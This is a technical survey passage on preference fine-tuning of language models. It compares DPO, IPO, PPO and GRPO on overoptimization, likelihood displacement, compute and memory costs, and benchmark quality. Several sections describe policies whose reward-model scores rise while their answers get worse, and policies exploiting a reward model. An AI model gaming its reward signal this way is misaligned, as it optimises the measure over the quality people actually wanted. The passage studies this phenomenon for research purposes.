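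A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because engineers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. If the difference in reward stops at 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, RLHF's optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^4$, or about 55. DPO would give the same odds if training stopped when the margin reached 2. RLHF's objective is therefore no safer here than DPO's, but RLHF has a separate reward model that engineers can regularise.

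Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They show that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that people prefer the policy's response, and log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.3% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \frac{u}{\beta}.$$

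Here $u$ is again the margin in implicit reward, so $h$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. IPO moves this gap towards a fixed target, while DPO always pushes it higher. In the worked example $h$ is 7 and IPO's target at $\beta = 0.1$ is 5, so IPO would narrow the gap and DPO would keep widening it. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and people always prefer the same one. IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO moves that probability towards 1 at either value.

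Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. IPO also does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss depends only on $h$, which is 7 for both policy A and policy B. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with IPO and found similar displacement.

### When better rankings come with worse answers

RLHF has a well-known failure called overoptimization, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2024 experiments. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, with seven values of $\beta$. They also tested IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches 1.

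As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$ often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline, and at 6.9 billion parameters it declined little or not at all. Under all three losses, $\beta$ still clearly affected the policy's final distance from the reference model, so practical runs evidently end well before the limit in which $\beta$ stops mattering.

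Neither the loss nor the preference accuracy of the implicit reward was a useful guide to win rate in the DPO runs, so an engineer watching only these two numbers would have had no warning that win rate was declining. Response length explained part of what the models had learned, and the implicit rewards of weaker models followed it more closely. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

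The win rates also fit a formula from research on RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a peak followed by a decline more than they support this particular formula.

The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which also gives the best reason not to count overoptimization against DPO alone. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second one. Too much optimisation can lower the gold score, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of several responses. Stiennon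 and colleagues had already seen the same decline in human ratings of summaries.

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and RLHF directly by training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and with GRPO on about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue replies. GRPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons. They varied $\beta$ for each method and had GPT-5.2 compare the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

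- For DPO, preference accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the KL divergence grew, while the win rate peaked and then declined.
- For GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested.
- At low KL divergence, before DPO's decline, DPO had the higher win rate for the same distance from the reference model.

He et al. attribute these results to the methods' different training signals. DPO uses real human labels, but only on a fixed set of responses, so its training signal becomes less relevant as the policy moves away from them. RLHF keeps scoring the policy's current responses, but relies on a reward model's estimates. This would explain why DPO leads near the reference model and declines further away.

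Another of their measurements supports this explanation. At several points in training, they sampled pairs of new responses from the policy and checked how often the implicit reward ranked them the same way as GPT-5.2. Agreement fell from 60.3% a fifth of the way through training to 54.6% at the end. The reward can therefore get worse at ranking the policy's current responses even as it gets better at ranking old ones. This run probably used their own variant of DPO, so the figures may differ for the original.

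The comparison doesn't show that GRPO is immune. He and colleagues point out that a flawed reward model can limit progress without causing a decline, and a decline might have appeared with even weaker restraint. In a separate test, they calculated implicit rewards for policies trained online, and at high KL divergence these agreed with held-out human labels less than half the time. They interpret this as a sign that the policies had exploited the reward model. That is plausible, but their DPO results show that accuracy on held-out pairs can be a poor guide to answer quality.

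The size of DPO's decline also depends heavily on tuning. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare computing requirements, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, so a well-chosen $\beta$ can evidently prevent most of the decline.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training early. Since the loss doesn't show when answer quality peaks, choosing the stopping point requires generating answers from several checkpoints and having people or a strong model judge them. This brings back some of the generation that DPO was designed to avoid, but only for evaluation.

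A second approach adds a term that rewards a high probability for chosen responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 4.2 for policy A and 5.4 for policy B, so training now favors policy A. Pal and colleagues proposed a term of this general kind, and Meta used one for Llama 3. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the drop in refusals. However, making $\alpha$ too large can hinder improvement. If the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses, improving on it usually means making them somewhat less likely, which the extra term penalizes.

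In the same experiment, removing the troublesome pairs raised the refusal rate more than the added term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is practical when the model writes its own responses and a program labels them, but it would waste a lot of money if the labels came from expensive human annotators.

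Other researchers change how strongly DPO pushes down rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's gradient weight often doesn't shrink enough for pairs containing them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also addresses the problem by limiting gradients, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance.

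Weakening the gradient can make a different fault worse. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* points out that DPO already weakens it too early on some pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. A good fix has to weaken the gradient on responses that are already rare without weakening it on pairs the policy still gets wrong. The number of competing proposals suggests that there is no agreed fix, and in September 2026 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described likelihood displacement as a critical issue.

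He and colleagues' solution, Ultra-DPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a small amount of reinforcement learning on the policy's new responses, with the implicit reward as the score. With a weight of 0.03 on the reinforcement learning, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 87.8%. At 0.05 it reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The implicit reward is highest for responses that the policy already favours more than the reference model does, so training on it reinforces existing drift. The DPO loss on human labels counteracts this only while the weight on the reinforcement learning stays small.

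## How much computation DPO saves

DPO needs less computation than RLHF, but estimates of the saving vary widely. PPO needs a little under three times as many arithmetic operations per response token as DPO. In actual training runs, reinforcement learning has used 1.6 to 14 times as much computation as DPO. Much of that variation probably comes from how many responses each team generated and how efficiently it generated them.

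### Operations per token

Let $P$ be the number of parameters in the policy, and suppose that the reference model, reward model and critic are all the same size. A forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes about $2P$ operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about $4P$, for a total of about $6P$.

| Step, per response token | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
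|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | – | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Recompute the policy's log-probabilities | – | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Run the reference model | $2P$ | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Run the reward model | – | $2P$ | $2P$ |
| Run the critic | – | $2P$ | – |
| Update the policy | $6P$ | $6P$ | $6P$ |
| Update the critic | – | $6P$ | – |
| **Total** | $8P$ | $22P$ | $14P$ |

The second row is there because generation software and training software round numbers slightly differently, and the probability ratios in PPO's objective should start at exactly 1.

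By this count, PPO takes 2.75 times as much computation as DPO, and GRPO takes 1.75 times as much. Neither figure includes training the reward model, which takes $6P$ per token of the preference pairs. DPO trains on the same pairs for $8P$ per token, so RLHF has already used three quarters as much computation as DPO before reinforcement learning begins. In practice, the share can be higher. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an open project to train chat models from Llama 3.1. The project's final 8-billion-parameter reward model took 72 GPU-hours to train, and DPO on the same preference data took 80.

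The count excludes prompt tokens and the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. It also assumes one update per response. PPO often reuses a batch, and with four updates per response its computation rises to $58P$ and GRPO's to $32P$.

The assumption that the networks are equal in size can also fail. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for their 175-billion-parameter policy. If the critic is equally small, it and the reward model together add only about $0.3P$, and PPO takes $12.3P$, about one and a half times as much computation as DPO.

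Good engineering can also remove some of the passes. Wei and colleagues took the old log-probabilities from the generation software and the critic's predictions from the forward pass that its update already needs. Those two changes reduce PPO to $18P$ and GRPO to $12P$. Their runs also needed no reference model, because they had no KL penalty, and no reward model, because tests or answer checks supplied the reward. That leaves GRPO with one generation pass and one update, or $8P$, the same as DPO.

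### Memory

Whether a team can run a method often depends on memory. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for the two running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

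| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO with cached reference scores | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |

With memory split perfectly across 80 GB GPUs, DPO and GRPO would each need two GPUs and PPO would need four. Real runs need more, because these figures leave out activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs) and the working memory for generation. Nearly all of the memory difference between DPO and PPO comes from the critic, since GRPO, which has no critic, needs only 14 GB more than DPO.

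The second row is possible because DPO's responses never change. Lambert and colleagues ran the starting model over the whole preference dataset once, stored the log-probabilities, and removed the reference model from memory. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this frees about 140 GB. They also processed the chosen and rejected responses in separate forward passes, which reduces the memory needed for activations. Training losses were nearly identical with and without the two changes.

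Caching the reference model's scores saves more memory than arithmetic. In a single pass through the data, the reference model still has to score every response once, so the total stays at $8P$ per token. Over three passes, the total falls from $24P$ to $20P$. PPO can't reuse scores this way across its training run because it keeps generating new responses.

### Why generation takes so long

Generation accounts for $2P$ of PPO's $22P$, or about 9%, but it usually takes a much larger share of the running time. The policy generates tokens one at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every parameter from memory. A policy with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 GB, and an Nvidia H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per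 second. A GPU generating a single response therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

Generating many responses at once is more efficient because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. The arithmetic would take as long as the reading at about 300 simultaneous responses. But each response needs its own stored results from earlier tokens, which take up memory and time to read. Short responses also finish early, leaving the GPU working on a few long ones. In training, one reading of the parameters can serve thousands of tokens.

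In *ReDiPPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no critic, on mathematics problems using two 4-billion-parameter models.

| | Responses up to 8,192 tokens | Responses up to 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generation's share of PPO's time | 56.1% | 62.2% |
| Generation's share without a critic | 71.1% | 75.4% |
| Extra time for the critic | 26.8% | 21.3% |

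A program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty, so these runs needed no passes through a reward model or reference model. If time depended only on the number of operations, generation would have taken about 11% of PPO's time and 20% of DAPO's. Each operation therefore took roughly ten times as long during generation as in the rest of training. The true factor may be a little lower, because Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt but did not train on them if all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

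In the last row, adding a critic increases DAPO's operations by 80% but its running time by only 21% to 27%. Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, saves a lot of memory but does not remove the slowest part of reinforcement learning.

Generation takes an even larger share for agents that work through long tasks. In the terminal tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, it took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours. Their best generation speed was 1,583 tokens per second on each H100, which for a 4-billion-parameter model is only about 1% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. That figure includes time spent waiting for the agents' commands to run. DPO avoids this generation step if the responses already exist.

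### Measured training runs

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with three offline methods, none of them DPO, by training 8-billion-parameter models at Nvidia. PPO took 730 GPU-hours on A100s, about 11 times as many as the most successful offline method, which took 65, including the time to generate responses and score them with a reward model. That method puts each response's score in the prompt during training, then puts a high score in the prompt when the model is in use. A simpler method, which trains only on high-scoring responses, took 27.5 GPU-hours.

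PPO should have used only about twice as much computing time as the 65-hour method, because generating, scoring and training take $22P$ operations with PPO and $10P$ with the other method. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to slow generation and to PPO's separate networks, which left GPUs idle while they waited for one another's results. They also acknowledge that they had not fully optimised their PPO system. The ratio of 11 therefore mostly reflects the software of 2023 and isn't a good estimate of what DPO saves today.

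Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several GPUs each) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing time in total. PPO's average score was slightly lower. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought that more tuning or computation might improve PPO. Even so, they decided that DPO was the more efficient choice for learning from preferences, and kept PPO mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer.

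In their larger final runs, DPO took 80 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,216 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning stage that followed took 520 and 2,880 GPU-hours, or 6.5 and 2.4 times as many. Because the two stages ran in succession on different data, these ratios don't measure what DPO would save on the same job, but they do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always take an order of magnitude more computation.

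He et al. give the most useful breakdown because they report the hours for the reward model and the policy separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four H100s, with responses of up to 256 tokens. The win rates are again measured against the fine-tuned starting model, and the hours exclude supervised fine-tuning, which all the methods share.

| Method | Reward model (GPU-hours) | Policy (GPU-hours) | Total | Final win rate |
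|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.70 | 18.70 | 84.4% |
| GRPO | 12.54 | 18.06 | 30.60 | 81.6% |
| PPO | 12.54 | 45.57 | 58.11 | 79.8% |
| Ultra-DPO | 0 | 27.88 | 27.88 | 87.8% |

PPO used 3.1 times as much computation as DPO, and GRPO used 1.6 times as much. GRPO's policy training took slightly less computation than DPO's, so DPO's entire saving over GRPO came from not training a reward model. A team that already had a suitable reward model would have saved no computation by choosing DPO over GRPO.

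GRPO still needs more computation per token than DPO, $14P$ operations against $8P$. Their equal policy costs therefore imply that GRPO processed little more than half as many response tokens as DPO, and probably fewer, because generation is slow. PPO's policy training cost 2.5 times as much as GRPO's, although it needs only 1.6 times as many operations per token, so the PPO run was probably longer or its software less efficient.

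In these runs, DPO used less computation than GRPO and PPO and had a higher win rate. The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the win rate over three random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points for DPO, 1.9 for GRPO and 3.0 for PPO, and GRPO did better than DPO on UltraFeedback.

Ultra-DPO, which also trains on newly generated responses, used 49% more computation than DPO. After 22.30 GPU-hours it had already reached a win rate of 85.9%, higher than the DPO run's best. Generating some new responses can therefore be worth the extra computation, even for a team that wants to avoid a reward model.

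The computation reinforcement learning takes also depends on how many responses it uses, which a per-token count doesn't measure. On the terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues found that PPO with batches of 128 responses matched GRPO with batches of 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic in advance took about 50 more GPU-hours, but PPO's total was still less than half of GRPO's. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO and used 18% to 29% less computation.

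Another way to save computation is to stop training the critic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic from an earlier PPO run on mathematics problems and used it as both the baseline and the reward. Because the critic could judge unfinished solutions, they could also cut responses short. Their method slightly outperformed ordinary PPO with the same limit on response length and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. However, the critic came from 800 steps of ordinary PPO on about 560,000 checked solutions, so the method saves computation overall only if a team would have done that training anyway or can reuse the critic many times.

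### Costs outside the DPO run

GPU-hour figures for DPO usually cover only training, not the work of making the preference pairs. RLHF needs pairs too, but its reward model can then score any number of new responses. DPO needs new pairs whenever a team wants to train on the policy's current responses, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Suppose the policy generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model of the same size ranks them. Each token then takes $2P$ to generate, $2P$ to score and $8P$ to train on. The total of $12P$ is close to GRPO's $14P$, and equal to GRPO's total when it doesn't recompute log-probabilities. If the policy generates four responses and DPO trains only on the best and worst, the total rises to $16P$ per trained token. This kind of DPO also brings back slow generation and usually the reward model, so most of the saving over GRPO is gone.

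DPO can reuse the same preference pairs across training runs. A team that wants to try five values of $\beta$ can generate and score the responses once, which takes $4P$ per token, and then train five times, which takes another $40P$, for a total of $44P$. Five GRPO runs would take $70P$, because each has to generate its own responses.

Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their pairs, which compared their own fine-tuned model's responses with those of other models. DPO worked better when they generated and judged new responses to prompts from existing preference datasets than when they used the original data. Their 80 GPU-hours for DPO don't include generating or judging responses. A less expensive judge can work nearly as well. In a test on 10,000 prompts, DPO models averaged 57.3 on benchmarks with GPT-4o's labels and 56.6 with labels from the openly available Llama 3.1 70B.

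Tuning can take more computation than the final run. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues report six DPO runs with different learning rates and data. If each took as long as the final run, the six together used about 7,300 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as the later reinforcement learning run.

He and colleagues considered 24 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for DPO, 15 each for GRPO and PPO, and five learning rates for the reward model. Based on the compute figures in the table above, running every combination to the end would take roughly 450 GPU-hours for DPO, 330 for GRPO and 750 for PPO. A wider search can thus make DPO use more compute overall than GRPO, even though a single DPO run uses less. With 15 combinations, DPO's total would fall to about 280 GPU-hours, a little below GRPO's.

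Mahadik and colleagues found short trial runs to be a fairly good guide to the best settings. Stopping all 24 trials after 30% of training and then running the best setting in full would reduce the total computation to about 150 GPU-hours.

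## Whether the saving costs quality

In direct comparisons from 2024, PPO usually produced slightly better chat models than DPO, and sometimes far better programming models. In most of these comparisons, the methods differed in both their loss and their training data, because DPO used responses collected beforehand while PPO used responses generated during training. Experiments from 2025 tested these two differences separately, and using newly generated responses mattered much more than the choice of loss.

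### Head-to-head comparisons from 2024

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue replies. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, and rated 28% as ties. The gap almost disappeared when GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the ones people had chosen in the dataset. PPO won 57% of those comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%.

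In their October 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues reprint the 42-to-30 result and conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in training. They add no comparison of their own. The result is weak support for such a general claim, because it shows only a moderate preference by one judge, on one dialogue dataset with a model from 2023.

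Xu and colleagues found a clearer difference on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They wanted the model to prefer the more helpful response when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Both methods started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
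| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Preparing the data raised DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points. But the last step of that preparation removed the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell sharply. DPO could beat PPO on helpfulness or come close to it on safety, but no version in the table did both. PPO did well on both without this preparation.

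The gap was widest on CodeContest, a set of programming problems. For each problem, a model wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on the public test cases and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the fine-tuned starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none.

This was also the least equal comparison. PPO got its reward from running the model's own new programs on test cases, while ordinary DPO learned from a fixed dataset of correct and incorrect programs. But the fixed dataset can't fully explain DPO's poor results, because iterative DPO also had test cases to label its pairs and still finished far below the starting model.

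PPO's effect on programming also depended on model size, and it improved only the larger models. On the introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 30.0% before either kind of training, 29.4% after PPO and 20.9% after iterative DPO. At 13 billion parameters, the figures were 33.7%, 36.4% and 33.0%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most careful comparison of that year. They started both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter model and gave them the same preference pairs, which PPO used to train its reward model. The table shows average scores across 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

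| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. By category, it led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Some of these averages depend largely on a single dataset. Nearly all of the safety lead came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO was 12.1 points ahead, and most of the truthfulness deficit came from Nectar, where it was 8.0 behind. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO was 2.2 points ahead in truthfulness. The coding lead is more convincing because it appeared with every dataset.

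PPO can also use a larger reward model, an option that offline DPO lacks. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 53% to 58%. The overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, even though the larger reward model was much better at selecting responses. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, the larger one improved scores by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8.

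PPO can train on prompts that have no preference labels. With GSM8K's training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it raised the starting model's accuracy from 46% to 62%. This is an advantage for a team with a specific task in mind, but adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not improve the overall average.

The Tülu 3 comparison put PPO slightly behind DPO, but an earlier round of the team's experiments, on UltraFeedback, is more revealing. The fine-tuned model scored 55.7, DPO 55.2, and two PPO runs 54.5 and 55.5, so neither method improved on the starting point. The team then tried a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the length of its response:

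$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

This version scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes through the data. With the other settings fixed, one pass gave 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4. Because settings alone can change the score this much, a 0.7-point lead of one algorithm over another is hard to interpret.

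Newer comparisons haven't produced a consistent winner either. In the *Ultra-DPO* experiments, whether DPO or GRPO came out ahead depended on the dataset.

### Whether data matter more than the algorithm

Lambert says that DPO comes out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model.

The best support for this view comes from Ivison and colleagues, whose own results favoured PPO. When they trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. The average difference between PPO and DPO was only 0.7 points.

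A range between extremes will always look large next to an average. The two lowest scores also both came from Chatbot Arena data. Training on the 2024 version cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because visitors to the site often preferred toxic answers. Without the Chatbot Arena datasets, the scores ranged from 56.2 to 61.0. That 4.8-point range is still four times PPO's largest lead on any dataset.

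Smaller changes to the data could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings, instead of the overall one, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO. Dataset size was a poor guide to quality. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave a score of 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, gave 58.1.

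The starting model mattered too. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same instruction data as their Llama 2 13B model. Before any preference training, the Llama 3 model scored 61.3, slightly above the 61.0 that the Llama 2 model reached after DPO.

The algorithm still matters. On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. Better data don't remove this difference, and a team with the best data and base model can still use PPO. A team that has to choose between improving its data and switching to PPO usually gains more from better data.

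Pan and colleagues cite earlier work, including that of Ivison and colleagues, as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO. The safety experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this claim, but the average scores reported by Ivison and colleagues do not. Across the five datasets they used with both methods, the gap between the best and worst average scores was 6.3 points for each method.

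The choice among DPO's many variants seems to matter even less. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared eight losses that train directly on preference pairs, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit post summarisation, models trained with seven of the losses beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, and those trained with the eighth did so in 87.2%.

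With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the four pairwise losses did score higher on Arena-Hard than the four pointwise ones, at 19.0 to 21.5 against 13.5 to 17.3. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests where a language model judges the responses. Pairwise losses, which include DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, while pointwise losses push each score towards its own target. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of the four pairwise losses taking the top four places would be 1 in 70.

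DPO scored 19.0, within the margin of error of the best loss. Tuning could make a much bigger difference than the choice of loss. Adding and tuning a $\beta$ in one pointwise loss that originally had none raised its win rate on the Reddit task by 43.4 percentage points. Gorbatovski and colleagues used only fixed data and did not test PPO, so their results show that DPO and similar offline methods are hard to tell apart, but not that DPO performs as well as reinforcement learning.

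Pan and colleagues studied what makes preference data good. They used a reward model to sort several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels, then trained the same model with DPO on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

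They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, which holds even if the labels do not follow Bradley-Terry. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

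If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right side reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO can at best reproduce the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits that of the trained model.

At the usual values of $\beta$, the limit is much looser. Suppose that good responses make up half of the reference model's output, 60% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones. The ratio in brackets is 1.2 for good responses and 0.8 for bad ones, so training multiplies the odds of a good response by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes good responses 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 57.7 and the share rises to 98%. DPO can therefore turn a small difference between chosen and rejected responses into a large improvement, as long as the chosen responses include some good ones.

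### Separating the loss from the age of the responses

DPO can train on new responses instead of old ones. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024. At each training step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a separate language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. IPO's loss can replace DPO's.

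This online version of DPO allows a fairer comparison. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using responses generated by a copy of the policy, and varied only how often that copy received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training began. Online DPO updated the copy after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The researchers also ran GRPO fully online.

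For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. GRPO used the same checker and reward model. In the table, Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judges Arena-Hard.

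| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard, with no change to the loss. Switching from online DPO to GRPO made almost no difference on Math500, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 4. In these experiments, training on newly generated responses clearly helped, and neither loss was consistently better. If only offline DPO and GRPO had been compared, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

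The offline responses came from the same starting model, so the improvement can't be due to replacing another model's writing with the policy's own. Recent responses were enough, though how recent they had to be depended on the task. In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. On Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps instead of every step lowered the score by 7 points, and on open-ended requests a gap of 100 steps made training too unstable to use.

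Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to combine the strengths of the two losses. They averaged the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response, so that it used the whole group as GRPO does, and then added the GRPO loss to it. Neither change made a substantial difference. Adding a term to keep up the probability of chosen responses, a standard remedy for likelihood displacement, did not help either, apparently because that probability never fell much. Training on recent responses may therefore reduce displacement as well, at least in mathematics.

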